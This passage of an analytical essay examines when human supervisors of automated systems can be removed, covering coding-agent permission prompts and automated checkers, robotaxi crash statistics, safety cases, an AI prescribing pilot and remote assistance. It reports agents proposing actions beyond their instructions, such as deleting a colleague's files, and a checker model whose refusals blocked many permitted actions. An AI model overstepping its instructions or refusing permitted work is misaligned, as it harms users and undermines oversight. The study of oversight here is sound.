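The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands that came later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. The software's rate stayed flat. The testers' results resemble the decline in the vigilance experiments, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points and do not show whether individual testers got worse.

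The test probably made people look worse than they are, because participants were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

The study gives no false-alarm rate for either side, and a reviewer who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have scored as well as the testers. The testers were probably better than random. Ordinary users reject about 3% of prompts, and if the testers raised false alarms at the same rate, their d' would be roughly 0.8, which is low but well above the zero that random refusal would produce.

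Evidence from real use is consistent with the test. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and those who approve actions manually may do different work.

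People did much better in two other experiments, where bad requests were common. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about an office agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which exceeded its instructions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that exceeded the instructions.

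These results suggest that the 13.6% figure reflects how people treat routine prompts rather than how well they can judge a command. Routine behaviour is the right thing to measure when choosing a default, because most users will behave that way. The case is weaker for an experienced engineer who reads each command on an important system, since the study shows little about how well that person would judge them.

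### What the software cannot know

The software's 89% also depends on the test, because the planted commands were plainly dangerous. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied harder cases in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks in which the request often did not state its limits. In one task, the user asks the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

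On these tasks, the three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits. Claude Code's checker did best, blocking 46% of the forbidden actions, but it also blocked 37% of the permitted ones, a difference small enough to be chance. It also gave inconsistent answers on the same 24 forbidden actions, missing 13 on the first run and 10 and 16 on later ones.

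The main cause was missing information. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that the action broke. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, such as allowing deletion only of the user's own files in one part of the system, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved: limits unstated | Limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: limits unstated | Limits stated |
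|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both misses and false blocks, which making the checker stricter could not do alone. A stronger model did not achieve this either. When Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's checker, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused to give a verdict in the slower check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

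The clearer requests also changed what the agents did. In 384 repeated tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action. But the added sentences came from the benchmark's answers, so they contained exactly the rules that mattered. A real user has to foresee which limits will matter. This is Miller's problem of the rules that supervisors leave unsaid.

### Reviewing plans and results

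This makes the user's input most useful before the agent starts. Users already seem to take plans more seriously than commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual action prompts. Some tools, such as the coding agent Devin, replace step-by-step approval with approval of the plan, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

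A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the purpose of the work and users see it before the agent has done anything. But the higher rejection rate does not prove that users catch more errors. They may reject a sound plan because they have thought of something better, and a first plan may need more correction than a routine command. An organisation could test this by planting faults in plans, as the vendor did with commands.

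Approving a plan does not make the agent follow it, yet Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. Screening software could catch some departures from the approved plan if the plan stated its limits and the software checked each command against them. The user would then plan the work and instruct the agent, while the software monitored it continuously.

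General rules set in advance are less promising. In Yan's experiment, one group could set rules beforehand for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could always allow the action, never allow it or make the assistant ask first. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond its instructions. The share of such actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action. Limits for a single task may be easier to set, because the user can picture what the agent is about to do.

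Yan's experiment also shows that a person can undo good screening. In another group, software picked out all seven excessive actions and referred them to the user, who approved 46%. Claude Code's screening mostly avoids this by sending the agent to look for another route. Still, some actions in the experiment were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and users may have welcomed the help.

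When a person must approve an action, the prompt should explain what the action would do. For example, an agent might ask to send an approved auditor a file that it built from raw invoices the user had said must stay private. Hossain and colleagues compared a conventional prompt with one that quoted the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. Approval of unsafe requests fell from 55.0% to 24.2%, while approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. People became stricter, but they also got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones (d' rose from about 1.3 to 1.8).

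The median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, which few people would accept for hundreds of prompts a day. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain chronological log with the same facts brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%, and the difference between the log and the clearer summary could be due to chance.

Most mistakes can still be fixed after a person reviews the finished work. In Anthropic's February sample of business and developer traffic, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, by Claude's own estimate. Anthropic notes that software suits this kind of review because people can test and compare it before release, whereas checking an agent's work in some other fields takes as much expertise as doing it.

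Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent most on subjects they did not know. Tests are a sound substitute for reading the code only if someone has made sure that they cover what matters, which is difficult if the agent wrote them. In a survey by Shukla and colleagues, 13 of 21 engineers worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code, which would also make them worse reviewers. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and others in which code changes written partly by AI received fewer review comments than purely human ones and went into use faster.

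Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents need more than a human in the loop, and they distinguish between auditing, monitoring and steering. Evidence from coding supports separating these practices. Software is better suited to screening a long run of commands, while people can contribute most by setting limits and examining finished work.

A few actions are so serious and permanent that neither automated screening nor later review is enough. Anthropic still advises users to review for themselves any high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems customers depend on). If people are asked to review only those changes, they have fewer requests to read and more reason to read them.

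## Deciding when the supervisor can be removed, and when to bring one back

Anthropic could compare its users with its screening software because both judged the same commands. A carmaker can't drive the same mile both with and without a supervisor, so it has to estimate how the car would do alone from miles in which someone was there to correct it. It learns whether the estimate was right only after removing the supervisor.

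### What a supervised record hides

Suppose a company tests a car with a trained driver at the wheel and records one crash per million miles. Ordinary drivers in four American urban areas had about four police-reported crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, according to *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). The test car looks about four times as safe.

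But the test driver intervened 10 times in every 100,000 miles, or 100 times per million. If 5% of those interventions prevented a crash, the driver kept five crashes per million miles out of the record. Alone, the car would have had about six, half as many again as ordinary drivers. The general formula is:

crash rate alone = supervised crash rate + (intervention rate × share of interventions that prevented a crash)

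The share is the difficult part to estimate because a prevented crash can't be observed. Engineers estimate it by replaying each intervention in simulation without the driver's action, which requires assumptions about how everyone else on the road would have reacted. Small samples add uncertainty. If 5 of 100 replays end in a crash, the 95% range for the true share runs from about 1.6% to 11%, so the driver may have prevented anywhere from two to eleven crashes per million miles. The formula also leaves out crashes that the supervisor caused, for example by braking needlessly in front of a lorry. Counting them would lower the estimate.

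*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in Arizona with trained operators aboard. The cars had 18 collisions or other contacts. Simulations of what would have happened without the operators' interventions added 29 more that the operators had probably prevented. The crash record therefore left out most of the contacts the cars would probably have had on their own.

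A company can learn a good deal by logging and replaying interventions before it removes the driver. But it should not rely on a falling number of interventions, because the number falls both when the car improves and when the driver becomes complacent.

### The rule of three

Once the driver has gone, the company can count crashes directly. A new service may have none at first, and a simple calculation shows how much that proves. If every mile carries the same independent chance p of a crash, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

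(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three explains why a test needs about 3,000 drivers, all punctual, to show that fewer than one in 1,000 will take over late. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of this size can't show it. The rule also assumes that future trials will resemble past ones, and that assumption fails if the company moves to a new city or changes the software.

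Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion. They concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before a launch.

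Less serious crashes are more common, so the distances required for them are manageable. Supervised miles don't count towards those distances, because a clean supervised record only puts an upper limit on how often the car crashes with a supervisor.

### Tesla's 380,000 miles

On 22 July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). If that is accurate, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about one notable incident per 127,000 miles.

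That is a weak result even if "notable" means any crash worth reporting to the police. Human drivers in Austin, where Tesla started, had 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles in the IIHS data, or one per 287,000. Over the distance Tesla's cars covered, they would have had about 1.3 such crashes on average, and none about 27% of the time. A fleet with twice the human crash rate would still have had none about 7% of the time.

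If "notable" means a crash with an injury, the claim is even weaker evidence. Human drivers in Austin had 1.42 such crashes per million miles, so most 380,000-mile stretches of human driving would include none.

If it means any crash that a company must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, the record was not clean. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's reading of these reports, counts three crashes a month involving driverless Tesla robotaxis from May to July, so at least six had happened before Tesla made its claim. Six crashes in 380,000 miles is one per 63,000 miles, and the 95% upper limit on the crash rate rises to one per 32,000.

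Many federal reports concern minor bumps, so Tesla could reasonably have left some out. But a company that decides which incidents are notable after seeing them can always report zero. It needs to publish its definition of "notable" first. Injury, airbag deployment and police-reportable damage would all work as criteria because human crash records include them too.

Tesla announced in early September that its Robotaxis had driven a million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), and by Motorhead's count they had driven nearly two million by the end of that month. Driverless crashes rose to nine in August, then fell to six in September, bringing the total to 24. The mileage grew faster than the crashes, although Motorhead sees a decline in safety. If Tesla had driven about half a million miles by the end of July, the rate fell from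 roughly 18 crashes per million miles to about 10 in August and September. With so few crashes, the drop could be chance.

It is still unclear whether Tesla's cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues read federal crash reports, most of them filed under an older and broader rule, and judged that only 22% described crashes that people would normally report to the police. If the same share of Tesla's 24 crashes were reportable, its rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, slightly lower than that of Austin's drivers. If all 24 were reportable, the rate would be 12 per million miles, more than three times that of Austin's drivers.

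### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has far more driverless miles. In the latest peer-reviewed crash comparison on Waymo's own list, company researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) analyzed 56.7 million of them. They found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The largest reduction by crash type was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

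Waymo has since extended the same method to 271.3 million miles. Teoh and colleagues made an independent comparison over 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, using Waymo's published mileage but selecting crashes differently. Both analyses leave out freeways.

| Comparison | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
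| Teoh and colleagues | With injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | With an airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | With serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Even the last row has enough data to be informative. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If the true average were three, chance alone could produce anywhere from zero to eight or nine crashes, but even eight or nine would be a reduction of about 85%.

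The main difficulty in comparing human drivers with robotaxis is counting the same kinds of crashes for both. People fail to report about half of all crashes, while robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact until the federal rule changed in June 2025. One report described a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Teoh and colleagues read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and well-known company name. They kept 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes for the comparison.

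They consider this count conservative, but their percentages imply that the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes they examined across all companies, slightly more than the 159 they judged reportable. Some officers may have come only because the car was a robotaxi. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be 64% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo would have needed about 203 crashes to match the human rate, so a few misjudged reports cannot explain the difference.

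The choice of human benchmark matters more. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable ones. Waymo's benchmark is human driving in the parts of the city where its cars operate most. With an estimate for unreported injuries added, that gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, and found a human rate of 1.27. Comparing Waymo's own crash rate with that figure, after the same allowance for unreported injuries, would lower the reduction from 90% to about 64%. The wider area probably includes easier driving, so this comparison likely understates the reduction.

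Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure, and nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across several companies. In one sample, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes, 44% of driverless crashes with passengers aboard, and 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the injury gap between driverless and human-driven cars. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, which answers most of the objection.

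The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Beating it shows that replacing typical drivers reduces crashes, which is what a city needs to know, but the car may still drive worse than an attentive, sober person. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that makes a somewhat stricter comparison. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment.

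Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are in fewer of them than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS data were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had about one in the 50 million miles Waymo drove. Waymo had none, which would happen about one time in three even if its cars were no safer. Waymo has now almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their calculation requires a record without deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit an empty Waymo and other stopped cars, killing someone. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

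This is good evidence for removing the driver from Waymo's cars on the city streets where they already run. It doesn't transfer to freeways, snow or another company's cars. Waymo also combines results from many software versions, so a new version could differ from the average.

### The safety case

A company can collect crash statistics of this kind only after it has removed the supervisor. To justify the decision beforehand, it needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo uses crash figures to assess whether people are better off than before, and a separate safety case to argue that a particular version is ready for the road.

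The argument starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller ones that engineers can test. Each needs evidence, and a careful author also states what would undermine it. A much simplified case for a robotaxi might contain these:

| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car avoids the crashes that its test driver used to prevent | Replays of every intervention | More crashes on the road than the replays predicted |
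| The car can cope with its own faults | Deliberate faults on a test track | A fault that leaves it unable to stop safely |
| The car recognises the limits of its operating domain | Trials with roadworks, floods and closed roads | The car drives into a closed road |
| Its safe stop leaves people safe | Trials of stops after collisions and in traffic | A stop that injures someone |
| The company will learn quickly of any failure | Crash reports, mileage records and outside audits | An incident that the company missed or did not fully report |

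Simulation can supply evidence about dangers too rare to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the software can avoid crashes of the kind people cause. Engineers have no reconstructions of new kinds of crash that only a machine would cause, so this method doesn't reveal them.

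The weakness of a safety case is that the company writing it wants a particular answer. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the safety case had missed the danger because they assumed the aircraft was already safe and treated the work as paperwork. A safety case is therefore much more trustworthy if an outsider has tried to find flaws in it.

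NHTSA wants to define the behaviours that a driverless car must be capable of, with tests to measure them, before the end of President Trump's term, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). This would give outsiders a firmer standard to check against. Tests will help with situations the regulator can list, though a developer could tune its software to pass them.

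Some argue that caution can also cause harm. Waymo points to RAND modelling which found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is sound if the cars are safer at release, but nobody can confirm that by driving them beforehand. It is a better argument for starting small and expanding quickly once results come in than for removing every supervisor at once.

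### Withdrawing in stages

A pilot in Utah shows how to start small. Since October 2026 the state has let software from a company called Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, by Becker's Hospital Review (2026), describes how supervision loosens:

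1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the software issues it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the software issues the prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The rule of three shows what clean results would prove at each threshold. The last column allows for a physician who, like many reviewers, tends to defer to the software and notices only half of its errors:

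| Clean cases | Upper limit on the error rate | Upper limit if the physician notices half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

A hundred cases without a mistake are weak evidence for ending prior approval. Software that makes a mistake with one patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 patients without one. The second threshold, 500 patients, is much more demanding, because the same software would have less than a 1% chance of reaching it without a mistake.

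The averages can also hide a problem that affects few people. Suppose one patient in 50 has a condition that makes a listed treatment unsuitable. The first 500 patients would include about ten with the condition, and ten correct decisions would show only that the software's error rate in such cases is below about 26%. Planting test cases with that condition would be quicker and safer than waiting for more real patients.

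The final stage works only if the sample is large enough. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 5%, a week's sample has a 64% chance of including at least one error. If the rate rises only to 1%, the chance is 18%, and the problem could easily go undetected for more than a month.

The early transition is still reasonable, because a mistake with a skin cream usually does limited harm and a physician who finds it a day later can contact the patient. The middle stage depends on being able to correct mistakes later. Cars have no equivalent stage, because reviewing a collision afterwards comes too late for the people in it. Carmakers can instead limit where the cars drive, how fast they go and how many are on the road.

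Tesla withdrew its supervisors gradually. It opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat of each car as a safety monitor, and began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. By July the service had expanded to only a handful of other cities, in Texas and Florida, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors in August.

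Seven months is not a reckless pace for one city, and the small fleet limited the harm that a serious fault could do. But outsiders have little way to check Tesla's decision. In Utah, anyone can see how many decisions a physician must review before supervision loosens. Tesla's public milestones were totals of miles, which don't show how often the monitors had intervened or what result would have delayed the next step. Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors aboard and 24 without, but these can't be meaningfully compared without the mileage for each. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company hasn't made clear whether its latest total includes supervised driving, so that total doesn't provide the missing mileage.

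A regulator setting up stages should decide beforehand how many cases each stage needs, how many errors it will tolerate, and what happens if there are more. Without the last two, a system could pass a stage just by reaching its hundredth patient or millionth mile, however many errors it made.

### One pilot at the controls

Airlines have considered a smaller step than removing the crew, called extended minimum-crew operations. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that some can rest while two fly. Under the proposal, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Supporters say that cruising is quiet and highly automated, and that airlines could make long flights with fewer pilots. Single-pilot operations would go further and put one pilot in charge of the whole flight.

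The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. The study, published in 2025, concluded that this could not be adequately shown with today's cockpits, even in the cruise.

Its reasons mostly concern what the second pilot does besides wait for an emergency. Two pilots check each other's actions, and a lone pilot may not notice a wrong setting. A lone pilot is also more likely to become drowsy, and has to leave the controls to use the toilet. If that pilot falls ill, someone must detect it and then wake the other, who will think slowly for some minutes after being asleep. The captain of Air France 447 came back from resting and could not work out what was wrong, and that flight had two other pilots at the controls, where the proposal would have left only one.

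EASA had to work through the hazards one by one, as a safety case does, and ask what would replace the second pilot in each, because counting safe flights could not have settled the question. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a trial would need three billion flight hours without such a failure to demonstrate that rate.

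Pilots' unions oppose the change and have an interest in the outcome, as do the manufacturers and airlines that support it. But the finding does not rule the change out. A cockpit that reliably detected an ill or sleeping pilot, caught wrong settings and could land the aircraft by itself would answer most of the objections. EASA is now studying how such equipment could first make two-pilot flying safer, which would let engineers measure what it catches while the second pilot is still there.

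The comparison with Tesla is somewhat unfair to both sides. Robotaxis replace ordinary drivers, whose safety record is much easier to improve on than that of a two-pilot airline crew, one of the safest arrangements in transport. A car can also stop when something goes wrong, which an airliner in flight cannot do. It makes sense to demand much stronger evidence for single-pilot flights than for robotaxis.

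### When to bring the supervisor back

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, seemed to have a good safety record in 2023. Its cars had driven more than a million driverless miles, and it reported fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers. On 2 October in San Francisco, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

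The car's safe response to a collision was to pull over. This would have been right in most crashes, but the software had not recognised that someone was under the car. A driver on board would almost certainly have kept the car still and got out to look.

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, and the company withdrew its driverless cars everywhere soon afterwards. Cruise had also not fully disclosed the crash to regulators, and NHTSA later imposed a consent order on it for this failure. Cruise returned to the road in 2024 with drivers at the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of that year.

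Suspending Cruise was justified, even though a rule based on crash rates would not have required it, since one crash hardly changes an average over a million miles. Any safety case for the car would have had to claim that its safe stop was safe and that the company would report failures honestly, and the incident disproved both claims. Every car in the fleet ran the same software, so any of them could have done the same thing the next day. A single event of this kind is reason enough to restore supervision until the company has found and fixed the cause.

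Crash rates are better for detecting a gradual decline. If a fleet normally has three crashes a month, it will have nine or more by chance in only about one month in 260, so nine should start an inquiry. The threshold has to rise with mileage, or a growing fleet will keep triggering inquiries. The count should also include only crashes relevant to the decision. Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, was in eight crashes in the two months after its launch (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the four in driverless service happened at about 8 km/h or less, and that the two with injuries occurred in high-speed trials with a test driver aboard. The total of eight is therefore a poor reason to put monitors back in the driverless service.

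American regulators cannot easily apply such a threshold, because companies must report crashes but not miles driven. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey says that current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues needed three people to read hundreds of reports, and finished a year and a half after the period they studied. Requiring companies to report monthly mileage by city, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately, would solve much of the problem at little cost to them.

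Restoring supervision can be partial. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, California asked the company to halve its fleet while the state investigated. Waymo's freeway suspension in November 2026 put trained drivers back on freeways but did not change its city service.

That case also shows how hard it is to decide when the supervisor can leave again. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway driving by July, after some drove through construction zones at speed. It must have resumed freeway driving by November, when the same kind of failure led to California's ban. Its cars also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses, which raises a similar question about whether the company's corrections worked.

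The rule of three gives the minimum number of trials needed to test a software fix. If a car used to misread one construction zone in 200, the new software would have to handle about 600 varied zones without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it is any better. Engineers can run many of these trials in simulation, but a driver should be at the wheel for those in real construction zones.

### Vehicles without a steering wheel

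A driver can be brought back only if the car has a place for one. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA allowed Amazon-owned Zoox to charge for rides in a vehicle with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Zoox still needed state and local approval, and may deploy at most 2,500 such vehicles over two years. NHTSA has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that people will never drive. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals and already carries passengers in Austin and Dallas.

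Removing the controls from an automated vehicle stops passengers from grabbing the wheel at a bad moment and makes it clear that no one on board is expected to take over if the system fails. Critics of nominal supervision should welcome that clarity, because a steering wheel doesn't protect anyone when the person behind it isn't paying attention.

Removing a car's controls also removes the easiest way to bring back a human supervisor. Waymo's freeway cars still had a seat and a wheel for a trained driver. If a fault appeared in a fleet without controls, the operator could restrict the cars to easier streets, have someone drive them remotely or take them off the road. Remote driving works poorly at speed because it depends on a radio link and on a person who can't feel the car move. An employee on board with a stop button could prevent some crashes, and a button would have been enough in the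 Cruise crash, where the car needed to remain stopped. In other crashes, though, stopping is the wrong response.

Emergency crews also lose the option of driving the car out of the way. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, has told companies to fix cars that obstruct emergency services, noting that crews don't bring extra people to drive them away. Extra people would not help with a Zoox or a Cybercab unless the maker had given them another way to move it.

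A company planning such a fleet should therefore collect its supervised evidence in test versions that still have controls, and keep some of those vehicles in service to check later software. The cap on Zoox limits the damage from an undiscovered fault, but less than it may seem, because 2,500 vehicles driving 100 miles a day each would cover Tesla's 380,000 miles in about a day and a half. Both evidence and the harm from a mistake would accumulate quickly, so the operator would need to be able to stop the whole fleet within hours.

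## Staffing remote help after the supervisor has left

The test of unsupervised operation is whether a late or mistaken answer from remote staff causes no more than a delay. Robotaxi companies say their cars pass this test. During the winter of 2025–26, Waymo's cars failed it in Austin because of a wrong answer, and in San Francisco because too many cars sent requests for help at once.

### How a car asks for help

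In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. The replies describe much the same procedure. Suppose a robotaxi finds its lane blocked near a pick-up point:

1. The software registers that it is unsure how to proceed. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl at this point. Waymo's keep driving if they can, and may ask even when the software could confidently go on.
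2. The car sends a question, and the company's system passes it to a free agent with the right training.
3. The agent sees the surroundings through the car's cameras, along with the question and often the software's proposed plan. Zoox's staff can also hear what the car hears.
4. The agent confirms a fact, approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage.
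5. The software compares the answer with what the sensors show at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to a pool and waits for the next request, which will probably come from a different car.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, an agent takes "a matter of seconds" on average to answer, and the software usually finds a solution before the agent replies. In a case Waymo filmed, an agent suggested a route and the car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking it. An unanswered question should not endanger anyone. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, writes that an Aurora driverless truck that received no answer would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

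The software therefore still decides whether to move, but the agent may supply the fact behind that decision. A car can easily reject a path that runs into a cyclist its sensors have detected. Rejecting a wrong answer about what a flashing light means is much harder, because the car requested help only because its software could not interpret the light with confidence.

### Advice and remote driving

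Six of the seven companies say that their staff only advise. Tesla also allows remote driving. The delays in this table are the times that information takes to travel one way between vehicle and agent, and they leave out the time the agent needs to think:

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
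| Motional | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, except for a 2 mph tool that no one has used outside training | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla's staff can nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its route or restart its systems. If these fail, they may take direct control of a car that is stopped or nearly stopped. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or the emergency services to reach it.

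Waymo's tool is for a car that has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road. An agent could use it to prompt the car to creep onto the shoulder at fixed steering angles. This is close to remote driving, although Waymo does not call it that.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels about 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph, so a remote driver sees obstacles late and steers even later. The report also treats Waymo's longer delay to its overseas staff as a safety risk. This is less convincing, because an extra tenth of a second matters little when an agent takes several seconds to look and answer. The greater danger when agents give advice is that the scene changes while they are thinking and the software fails to notice.

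The report's argument about knowledge of the road is stronger. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence, and some questions depend on American traffic law. Waymo replies that it trains them in the road rules where its cars drive and gives the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. But an agent in Michigan made the best-documented mistake, so overseas staffing does not explain it.

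### What the companies keep secret

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is a poor guide to how well its cars drive, since the software resolves most of them on its own. That is a fair objection to a raw count, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the car's plan. That figure would largely meet the objection, and Waymo withheld it too.

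Without these figures, outsiders cannot distinguish a car that needs a person once a month from one that needs a person every few minutes. They also cannot judge whether a company has enough agents, or whether its fleet is growing faster than those agents can support. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its software has become better at getting around obstacles, but these are shares of an unknown total, so they do not show how often the cars request help.

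A company could lower a published rate by setting its cars to request help less readily, just as a complacent test driver lowers the number of interventions. Regulators would have to consider the rate alongside crashes and traffic violations.

### A wrong answer in Austin

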